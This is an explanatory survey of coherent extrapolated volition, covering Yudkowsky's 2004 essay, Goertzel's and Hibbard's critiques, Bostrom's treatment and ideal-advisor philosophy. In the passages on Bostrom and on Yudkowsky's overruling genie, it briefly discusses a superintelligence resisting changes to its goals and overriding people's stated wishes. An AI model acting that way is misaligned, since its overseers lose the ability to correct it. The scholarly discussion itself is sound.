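# The reception of coherent extrapolated volition and its aggregated and blended variants

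## What did the 2004 proposal say?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI), one far more capable than any human, should act on what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published the idea in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Researchers still cite it, for example in *Positive Alignment* (2026), as an early version of "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later offered two variants as easier to build, coherent aggregated volition in 2010 and, with Joel Pitt, coherent blended volition in 2012.

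The essay's first title was "Collective Volition". In an announcement that the Foresight Institute (2004) posted in June, Yudkowsky described it as a non-technical account of the "what-it-does" of a Friendly AI. This was his name for a superintelligence that is safe and good for people. He added, presumably in jest, that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the point at which machines surpass human intelligence), he would assume the whole human species was content for him to go ahead.

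CEV addresses only one part of what Yudkowsky thought building a Friendly AI requires. The other parts are keeping the AI's goal fixed while it rewrites its own code, and specifying goals in a way that does not accidentally kill everyone. He thought accidental catastrophe was by far the hardest thing to avoid. For example, an AI that learned to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The essay addresses the remaining question of what would be worth asking the AI to do if all the engineering worked, which he compared to explaining toast rather than a toaster oven.

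### Decisions and volitions

Fred has to choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but there is also a sense in which he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition". A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. One can explain this failure by Fred's disappointment, by his predictable regret, or by saying that he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. Yudkowsky goes on to generalise a fourth explanation, that Fred would have chosen box B had he known one simple fact, the location of the diamond.

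The proposal uses "extrapolation" to mean working out what a person would want under improved conditions. People do this constantly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you suppose the friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

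The inference gets much longer with harder questions. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible futures would also produce different educated Freds, who would write different code. But some of his present wishes are still relevant. He would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

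Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so somebody has to define a procedure for estimating it, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". It takes in knowledge about the person, possibly a complete readout of their brain, together with whatever else the AI knows, and outputs an estimate of their volition. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it estimates volition, since someone could give that name to a program that models the person as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The proposal therefore depends on which dynamic the programmers choose, and most of the essay describes conditions that a good one should meet.

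### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three quantities for describing how an extrapolation can go wrong. He calls them ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable because several outcomes are likely. For example, your volition about a banana has spread if there is a 30% chance that you will want one tomorrow, and whether you do depends on something random or on a calculation too large for anyone to do.

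Muddle is self-contradiction in what a person wants. For example, someone might not want the banana if they got it, yet complain indignantly if they didn't get it. Fred can also be muddled about the diamond if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be bewildered to find box A empty.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to the person only after long education and argument. At long distance, the person as they are now could not understand the wish at all. Outrage at a wish does not indicate long distance, since a person has to understand a wish fairly well to find it outrageous.

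Yudkowsky would let one person act on another's extrapolated volition only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. Society makes an exception for parents and children, which he considers dangerous. He holds that a very powerful machine calls for different precautions. In his view, giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when he indignantly orders it to stop talking back, is not far from shooting him. He would therefore let an AI overrule people's stated wishes in cases where he would forbid a friend to do so, which makes sense only if the AI extrapolates better than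 the friend.

### The definition, clause by clause

The essay's central definition, which Yudkowsky calls "poetic", describes what humanity would wish for with more knowledge and faster thinking, if people were also closer to who they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". Further clauses restrict which of these wishes an AI should act on.

The case of Fred and the boxes illustrates knowing more. The example for thinking faster is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, they would see and prefer a neat method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends thinking faster to include thinking smarter, with more neurons or more computing power. He notes that distance grows as the result becomes harder for the present person to understand.

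Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about the people we wish we were with a story in which Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. When the AI extrapolates his growth, this hope gets stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that such beings are a myth. When it reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred repudiates the murder and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and he classes this as a medium-distance conclusion.

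In this story, Fred's own standard rules out the murder. (Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, but he sets that aside to ask what would count as helping Fred.) By the same reasoning, if Fred approved of his hatred on reflection, his wish would stand, at least until other people's wishes were considered. To explain this clause, Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", what we are, from the "humane", what we, being human, wish we were. Extrapolating toward the humane may increase spread, because someone who has not decided what kind of person to become has left hundreds of later choices open. It may also reduce spread, since a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if nicer, predictably move to Australia.

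To extrapolate who people would be if they had "grown up farther together", the AI would have to model how they influence one another. It should not model the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because some of what makes people kinder is social. It could leave out influences that people would judge not worth extrapolating, and Yudkowsky's example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. His later version on Arbital starts from a single person and lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control.

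One restricting clause requires that the extrapolation converge. If humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Another clause requires that the extrapolation proceed as we would wish, so the AI would first work out whether Fred wants a given desire to count, and only then what his volition recommends. A clause on interpretation permits the dynamic to rewrite or replace itself. The clause saying that people's wishes should cohere, which gave the proposal the word "coherent" in its name, has its own rules.

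### Adding up the wishes

In CEV, coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. It rises with the number of people who agree and with how much they care, whether out of strong emotion or settled philosophy. It falls with active disagreement, though muddled opposition counts for less. A majority is therefore not decisive by itself, and Yudkowsky supposes that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He says that these variables are quantitative, but he gives no scale for the strength of a wish and doesn't say how much muddle should reduce its weight, so the percentages are only illustrative.

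The rules also require less agreement for an AI to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Spread, muddle and distance weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. If there were an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to make people today fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

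The AI should leave alone any subject on which people's wishes don't cohere. For example, according to Arbital, if people's wishes cohere on avoiding destruction by a paperclip-making machine but not on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and let people choose their own toppings.

An AI that finds the whole calculation too chaotic to extrapolate, with too much spread and muddle, is under a stricter rule and must not guess. A young Friendly AI would instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky did not think success required great precision, however. The AI would extrapolate a range of possibilities for the population as a whole, and might conclude with 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on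 some proposition. He guessed that humanity would want the AI to "satisfice", or find something good enough across that range. He thought of this as emergency first aid for civilisation, after which people would go on deciding their own future.

### The initial dynamic and the Nice Place to Live

The essay describes two roles for CEV. It could be an initial dynamic, the procedure an AI starts with, which may replace itself once it has worked out what people want instead. It could also be what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement of the world. He meant it mainly as an initial dynamic, as a way to find out what humanity would like to have running. That might be a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or something that involves no Friendly AI at all.

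This confused readers from the start. One correspondent on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed the essay, thought the collective volition was data the AI would consult to learn what humans want. In *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied that the AI would treat its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. "Decide" is broader than "want" here. People do not act on a utility function, a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes, so an AI could not simply copy one from them. And since the collective volition would also decide what happens to the AI's own code, it could choose to change that code or replace it.

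CEV would need some additions to serve as a Nice Place to Live. Yudkowsky suggests a small set of background rules that would work like laws of nature and would not control the details of individual lives. People should be able to learn and understand all of them in a reasonable time. One current background rule, which he would like to remove, is that people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die. He keeps such rules out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses, add complexity, and would be harder to remove later than to add.

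When he first wrote the essay, Yudkowsky conflated the roles of the initial dynamic and the Nice Place to Live, and in the passage where he separates them he exclaims that the text is already obsolete. Requiring broad agreement is reasonable in a place to live, but in the initial dynamic it might make the programmers' first choices almost impossible to undo, since a system that requires compromise on everything also requires compromise on how to abolish compromise. He therefore moved the rules about coherence and influence to the Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, provided that they did not get in the way of finding better rules, and a strong enough agreement might have to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The special caution about "yes" looks like one of the essay's main safeguards, but after this correction it is not a firm part of the initial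 dynamic.

Why go to such lengths to avoid simply telling the AI what is good? Yudkowsky's answer is that any list would leave things out. Treat human values, for the sake of argument, as a sum

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

with one term for each of a couple of hundred human drives. A programmer who writes ten commandments gives the AI at best ten rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀. Even if the copies were perfect, the AI would disregard U₁₁ and everything after it, and could protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He grants that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, which only makes the transfer less exact.

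Yudkowsky also argues from fairness. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that would rescue even a badly mistaken person, and that he would accept because he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate volition, and to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Islam. Yudkowsky then takes this advice himself. The argument works only on people who already suspect they may be wrong. He acknowledges this and sets aside projects whose members simply want to rule the world.

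### Why the collective comes first

Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating each person separately and giving each their own wish as a first arrangement, though he accepts that it might make a good final one. A collective procedure can hand everything over to individuals, but starting with individuals is what he calls a "one-way hatch". Individual volitions, each confined to its own share, could not rewrite the rules that divided them up and govern how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever.

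The case of infants illustrates how serious such a mistake could be. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, although its genes and parents steer it that way. An AI that extrapolated only from the infant's own mind might turn it into some kind of super-infant. Yudkowsky suspects that most people would object, but he admits that a later civilisation might not. A collective procedure leaves this question open, as well as whether chimpanzees should count as citizens.

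One reader, a libertarian, told Yudkowsky that the idea still felt wrong because a majority could coerce people who had never consented. Yudkowsky replied that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He would also advocate starting with individuals if they could hand power to a collective procedure, rather than the reverse. But he would not write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and guessed that the dynamic's successor would contain such a bill anyway. His argument shows that a collective procedure could give power to individuals, but whether it would depends on what the extrapolated majority is like, and he allowed that most people might turn out to be selfish.

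### The Last Judge

The procedure might also run exactly as its designers intended and still do harm. For this case Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and can only let the AI proceed or stop it. The judge can't edit the outcome, because anyone who could would in effect be ruling the world. Yudkowsky puts the programmers under the same restriction, so they may switch the AI off but not steer it.

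If the answer is no, the programmers might try again from a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human with a push toward altruism. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries. Picking one of three options gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. He would consider it a sign of incompetence if they went through sixteen solutions to find one they liked.

It is hard to say what the Last Judge should look for. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even the abolitionists, who might be glad that slavery had ended, would mostly recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He argues that any future better than the present will contain something that horrifies us, so the judge's horror would be poor evidence that the AI had gone wrong. He leaves it to a future theory of Friendly AI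 to settle whether a Last Judge is necessary, although the judge is the main protection he can offer in his exchange with the libertarian.

The later version on Arbital describes two dangers. Ancient Greeks who built a CEV and peeked at the result might be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle and override it, but if they refused on principle to peek, they might miss a fault in their program and be turned into paperclips. The single bit is a compromise that lets the programmers check the machine while limiting the temptation to take it over. To make sure they learn nothing else after a 0, the page suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off when the answer is no.

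### What the essay leaves out

The proposal's largest omission is a method. Yudkowsky states what he wants but says bluntly of the essay, "It doesn't say how to do it." It contains no algorithm for extrapolating a mind. He thought that anyone who tried to write one as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and that the programmers would have to teach the task to an AI that was already generally intelligent. When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, he described the result that the AI should approximate, but not how to compute it. The AI should approximate what one would find by inserting new knowledge into a person's mind, having them sit and think for a year, and seeing what their opinion was after fifty years of growing up.

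Another reader asked whether a model detailed enough to predict people might itself be a person. Yudkowsky hoped that coarser models could be enough for predictions about a whole population. But he worried that a ban on sentient simulations might bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting, and he told the reader to ask again in a year.

Yudkowsky did not want people to guess what humanity's extrapolated volition would favour, which he considered great fun but useless. He announced on the SL4 list that people could point out problems with the proposal for free, but anyone who wanted to argue about what the volition would favour would first have to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

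## Who took the proposal up, and who rejected it?

The first objections came from readers on the SL4 mailing list. Yudkowsky printed a selection of them at the end of the essay, with the questioners' names and his answers. His selection includes some people who were clearly not persuaded.

### The SL4 readers

Two passages by Yudkowsky troubled Christian Rovner, a libertarian who worried about coercion. In one, Yudkowsky imagined learning that he belonged to the 5% of humanity whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free everybody. He commented, "the hell with it". In the other, 80% of humanity form one coherent group and 20% form another, and the 80% vote to disenfranchise the rest or to make sure they grow up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility. He also described a rule that a selfish majority might adopt without losing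 anything, which would let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them.

Yudkowsky attributed Rovner's discomfort to a belief that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. An AI can find such a belief only in the minds of the people who hold it, and if most extrapolated people don't hold it, it may be outvoted. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want to be bound by a small minority's idea of an inalienable right. Rovner said no, it should bind only the minority themselves. But that would mean building in individual volition from the start, which Yudkowsky had already rejected. Rovner said he thought he understood, but it still felt uncomfortable.

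The discomfort seems reasonable. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an AI has to learn about rights from people, but not that it should let a majority decide. His rules on coherence would have given Rovner some protection, but he no longer guaranteed that the initial dynamic would include those rules.

Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself. She thought the AI's help would be an alien gift from outside, whatever one called the AI. Yudkowsky answered that CEV could give people a breathing space to grow up. He added that the Singularity Institute's programmers and donors were human and intended the repair, so humanity would still be solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level". This establishes who gets the credit, but Atkins was asking whether people would become capable of looking after themselves. Yudkowsky answers her better elsewhere in the essay, where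 he says that a person's present decisions count for something in their extrapolated volition, and that the two should diverge less as people become wiser. He expected that people's direct votes would eventually determine what the AI did, without anyone having to program a handover.

Atkins also suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than the collective, perhaps one that most people would reach once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that he was already trying to extrapolate what people would want once they were wise enough. An AI can't begin by asking what you would call wise if you were wiser, because the question is circular, but it can ask what you would call wise if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting person the same question. He disliked giving wise and kind people extra votes because programmers who chose the criteria would be taking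 over the world by proxy. If even the best people were not good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them as well, and he asked why it should not then extrapolate everyone.

Yudkowsky exempted people who pointed out problems from his fee for arguing about outcomes, but warned that he would bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if". He decided which comments were exempt, and the distinction is hard to apply to a worry like Rovner's, which depends on what a majority might turn out to want.

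Ben Goertzel was a sceptic on the same list five years before he published his first variant. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) supposed that very intelligent minds tend to settle into one of a few end states, and that the same person could reach different ones in different surroundings. The AI might then choose the end state that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings. Goertzel was not at all comfortable with settling the next phase of the universe this way. He also did not think that a Last Judge who could say only yes or no would be enough. A judge might prefer to divide the universe among the end states in proportion to their probability, but possibly none of the resulting groups would want that either.

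Goertzel suggested repeating the extrapolation. Humanity would study the first result, a second machine would extrapolate the wishes of people who had studied it, and so on. Once successive results agreed for a few rounds, people could begin to trust them. He liked that living people would help decide their own fate, but he offered the scheme mostly for amusement and thought that accurate extrapolators would be far harder to build than superhuman AI.

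Yudkowsky had warned against something close to this. When Philip Sutton asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the CEV, Yudkowsky said it would have no moral authority and nobody would be obliged to agree with it. But he guessed that it would harm people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. He thought people should invent their own philosophies, or they might one day know no way to answer a question except by consulting their volition. Goertzel's scheme has no safeguard against this kind of dependence. If people deferred to the first result, later rounds would match it, but the match would be no evidence that the result was right.

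### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a more systematic attack, *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard 2005). He had criticised the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines on Friendly AI in *SIAI critique*, which he posted to SL4 and another mailing list. He considered the new essay an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken". In his rival proposal, an AI would recognise expressions of human happiness and unhappiness, combine them across all people, and learn to behave in ways that make people happy in the long term.

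Hibbard's first complaint was that Yudkowsky told people to ignore politics. He inferred that the institute must be planning to build AI before anyone else, which he found hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if the institute came first, he expected the government to seize the project. He cited George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it.

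The 2004 essay only partly addresses the problem of rival groups. Yudkowsky's appeal to fairness is meant to give them less reason to fight over the AI's goals. He also assumes that his project must finish before someone else builds a self-improving AI without the safeguards, but he doesn't explain how it would win or what would stop the others. Hibbard saw that this matters most when CEV fails, because if the AI finds no coherent volition and shuts down, other groups can still build a superintelligence by other means. Yudkowsky says that the programmers can refuse to go ahead at any point before the launch and leave humanity "no worse off than before", but if competitors are close behind, refusing might only let one of them launch first.

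Hibbard (2006) pressed the point in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, submitted that May. He asked whether the institute meant to take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without government action. Yudkowsky later faced a similar accusation, that he was in effect declaring total war on the rest of humanity. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called this unfair because the programmers would not give the AI their personal values. They would have it combine the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", meaning the views that people might hold once their principles and particular judgments no longer conflicted. This is a good reply to the charge that he wanted to impose his own values, but it doesn't answer Hibbard, who was asking what would entitle a small group to launch such a machine and how it could keep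 others from launching theirs.

Hibbard's second complaint concerned the AI's motives while it is still developing. He read CEV as relying on a mature superintelligence to discover the right values without specifying what would motivate the AI until then. He argued that learning from reward drives the development of intelligence in human brains and evolution, and that an AI without it would be much less efficient, perhaps impossibly so. Yudkowsky's essay does not fill this gap. He describes a young AI that calls a programmer when it is unsure, and programmers who improve the initial dynamic over several years, but he leaves the technical side to a separate theory of Friendly AI.

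Yudkowsky and Hibbard were still arguing about reward in 2006, after Yudkowsky used Hibbard's happiness proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that other researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published his comment. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning only as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and he said Yudkowsky made the same separation.

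Hibbard's third complaint was that extrapolation belongs in a theory of intelligence, not a theory of friendliness, because any real intelligence predicts the future in order to pursue its values. Without this confusion, he thought, CEV looked much like his own proposal. The 2004 essay offers a reply. The AI's ordinary intelligence would do the predicting, and the theory of friendliness would specify what to predict, namely what a person would want after certain changes to their knowledge and character. This differs from predicting what will make Fred happy. In the story about Steve, the murder might please Fred as he is, but he would reject it if he hated Steve less.

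Hibbard also argued that Yudkowsky was inconsistent. Yudkowsky had used the example of smiley faces to ridicule AIs trained on smiles, and Hibbard objected that a superintelligence could surely tell a person from a drawing. Yudkowsky also wrote that the rules of his own system would change if people screamed, so he seemed to assume that his AI could recognise emotions when other AIs could not. But the smiley-face AI might know that the faces are not people and make them anyway, because its training gave it a goal that they satisfy. Yudkowsky still needs to explain how to make an AI care about the people behind the signals, which the essay does not do.

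Yudkowsky did not think that people would use CEV forever, and he expected them to replace it, so the objection that CEV assumes a "final" state of human history is mostly a misreading. He encouraged the mistake by writing of "final dynamics" and of a Last Judge who would look at the final outcome. The objection also reflects a real disagreement, since Hibbard wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting, whereas Yudkowsky thought the programmers must at some point make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion.

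Hibbard's last point was about the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goals would stay the same as it rewrote itself. He relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The theorem does not imply that the stability of a particular AI's goals is one of those statements. Hibbard also relied on the physicist Roger Penrose's disputed argument that machines built on such systems must be less capable than humans.

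### From machine ethics to *Superintelligence*

Supporters of the proposal began presenting it at the end of the decade to academics in machine ethics, a field that studies how to make artificial agents behave morally. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, noted that researchers in the field usually had in mind robots with limited autonomy, which people would improve gradually and which would live within human society. Those assumptions make the problem much simpler, and they may not hold for machines at least as intelligent as humans.

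Nick Tarleton's *A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) proposed CEV as an alternative to programming an AI with a specific moral theory, which he argued would raise both philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties. He compared CEV with other methods of creating artificial moral agents and described the parts that Yudkowsky had left vague or uncertain. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, made a similar recommendation. It used evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended "ideal preference" theories, which define value by what people would want under better conditions. Tarleton published his paper through the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser was running it by 2012, so these papers are weak evidence that the idea was spreading beyond its original circle.

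Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought CEV to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014), where it was his main example of indirect normativity. He observed that no moral theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and that earlier generations held moral beliefs that now seem appalling. Anyone who fixed an AI's values today would probably build in some serious mistakes, so Bostrom argued that we should leave part of the choice to a superintelligence, which would be better than we are at working out what is true. He related CEV to "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which explain what is good or right through the judgments of a fully informed and impartial observer. But he pointed out that CEV need not be a moral theory, so one can support it without believing that whatever humanity would want is therefore good.

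Bostrom replied to two objections to CEV. The first was that even a superintelligence could not find out what idealised people would want. He answered that we can already make some sensible guesses, for example that our volition would more plausibly favour rich and happy lives than have us all sit on stools in a dark room in pain. The second was that a mixture of everyone's values might be as unappetising as a mixture of everyone's favourite dishes. He answered that CEV acts only where people's wishes agree, so, in the same analogy, the AI could prevent food poisoning and leave the cooking to people. Both replies assume that people's extrapolated wishes would converge at least on basic matters.

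Bostrom also strengthened the argument that CEV could reduce conflict. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist would both dislike a compromise in which girls could go to school only up to ninth grade. But each might accept CEV in the hope of complete victory, because each expects that people who knew more and reasoned better would agree with them. This works only for people who are confident that reflection favours their views, and only while nobody knows the result. Bostrom added that groups might still fight because they doubted that a rival's AI would work as advertised, which brings back part of Hibbard's worry about politics.

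Bostrom's account also partly answers Hibbard's question about the growing AI's motives. From the start, the AI would act on its best estimate of what our extrapolated volition favours, and it would have good reason to improve that estimate. If it judged that we would probably object to simulations full of suffering, for example, it would avoid running them in its research. But the AI would first have to be able to understand the goal. Bostrom thought that an unintelligent AI might be unable to represent a human value at all, and that an already superintelligent AI might resist attempts to change its goals. He called this the value-loading problem and did not claim to have solved it.

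### Should an AI do what is right instead?

Bostrom also considered a rival goal, moral rightness, in which the AI would work out what is morally right and do it. If it concluded that there are no objective moral truths, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down. Moral rightness would avoid several awkward choices in CEV, such as how much agreement to require and how easily a majority could overrule a minority. It would also protect against humanity's extrapolated wishes turning out to be odious. Philosophers do not agree on what "morally right" means, but Bostrom doubted that this was much of a disadvantage, since "more the people we wished we were" is hard to define too.

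His larger worry was that the morally right action might be terrible for us. He therefore described a weaker version, moral permissibility, in which the AI chooses whatever humanity's CEV would prefer among the actions that morality allows. How much this helps depends on which moral theory is true. If morality sets only a few basic limits, it may leave plenty of room for our wishes. But if an action is permissible only when no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering, an AI might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

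Bostrom said he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals and give up everything else. He thought this was consistent with giving morality great weight, since a hundred billion galaxies would still be producing pleasure. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to judging it. Keeping the preserve might mean that 10²⁴ beings thrive there when 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have existed. If the theory is true, this would be far worse than every immoral act ever committed on Earth. Häggström compared Bostrom's talk of fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shared Bostrom's preference for the preserve and was not sure what he would do.

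The exchange provoked an argument in the comments on *Superintelligence 24*, part of a LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book. One reader was shocked that anyone could call it monstrous to ask for one galaxy after filling the rest of the universe with good. The same reader suggested that in an infinite universe, a finite gain might make no moral difference. Another replied that by this logic no finite action would matter. That reply seems right, and Häggström's objection still stands. On the theory Bostrom assumed for his example, the amount of pleasure lost is what counts, however small a fraction of the total.

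Häggström also considered the grimmer possibility that every conscious being experiences more suffering than pleasure, and that we have evolved to be deluded about our own happiness. If pleasure and suffering were all that mattered, the best possible world would contain nobody, and an AI whose goal was moral rightness would try to exterminate all conscious life. CEV would be safer as long as people's extrapolated selves still wanted to live. But it would not protect anyone whom those selves were willing to harm, so the choice between the two goals depends on which risk one fears more.

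Bostrom considered telling the AI to do whatever we would have had most reason to ask of it. Some philosophers believe that people always have most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, the AI might kill everyone because that was morally best. He then considered telling the AI to be "nice", but found that this meant little unless the AI could work out what its programmers intended. The natural way to define their intentions was to ask what they would choose if they were smarter and better informed, which led him back to something like CEV. He regarded CEV as only a rough schematic, but hard to avoid.

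### Forums and journals

Much of the detailed criticism appeared outside academic journals. Goertzel wrote to a mailing list, Hibbard posted his critique on his own web pages, and Häggström posted his on a blog. Around 2010, forum readers were still asking whether anyone had worked out how to compute even one person's extrapolated volition. Some said they would rather have people negotiate, since they at least understood how that works. At about the same time, a Wikipedia editor merged the article on CEV into the one on Friendly AI because it still had only primary sources.

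Academic work such as *Positive Alignment* has more often used CEV as a reference point than tried to develop it. The journal article *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* treats the Moral Machine as an implementation of CEV. The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It collected their judgments on a very large scale, but Yudkowsky would call these decisions, and someone would still have to extrapolate volitions from them.

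## Would extrapolated wishes be definite, and would people's agree?

CEV can work only if each person's extrapolated wish is definite enough for an AI to act on, and if different people's extrapolated wishes agree on something that matters. Critics have doubted both, and the doubts are separate. If what Fred would want after long reflection depends on which book he happens to read first, CEV has a problem even if Fred is the only person alive. And even if every extrapolated wish is definite, people may still want incompatible things.

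### The ideal advisor

Moral philosophers worked on idealised wishes long before anyone thought of giving them to an AI. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. This explains why it would be bad for someone to get a glass of bleach they asked for because they thought it was water. But it creates a difficulty, because a person who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, while their fully informed self already knows and would not bother. To solve this, Peter Railton proposed in 1986 asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Connie Rosati later named such views "Ideal Advisor" theories.

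Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the demands on the advisor's knowledge grow. The advisor must know about both the thing desired and the alternatives, and be able to understand those alternatives. To choose between two films, the advisor must know what effect each would have, which may mean having seen both. By the same reasoning, an advisor who compares whole lives may have to have lived them all.

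Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. He held that some lives can be judged only by living them, but that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The most promising way around this is amnesia, where the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel replied that remembering a life after living many others may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. He also worried that, because a person's outlook changes over time, they have many possible advisors, who may disagree. Another worry was that an advisor used to perfection might see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

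Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. She argued that what is good for you must connect with what you care about, and an advisor's wishes may not. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how a tactless person hurts their friends. If the tactless person has none, they may care no more about the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also doubted that one advisor could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

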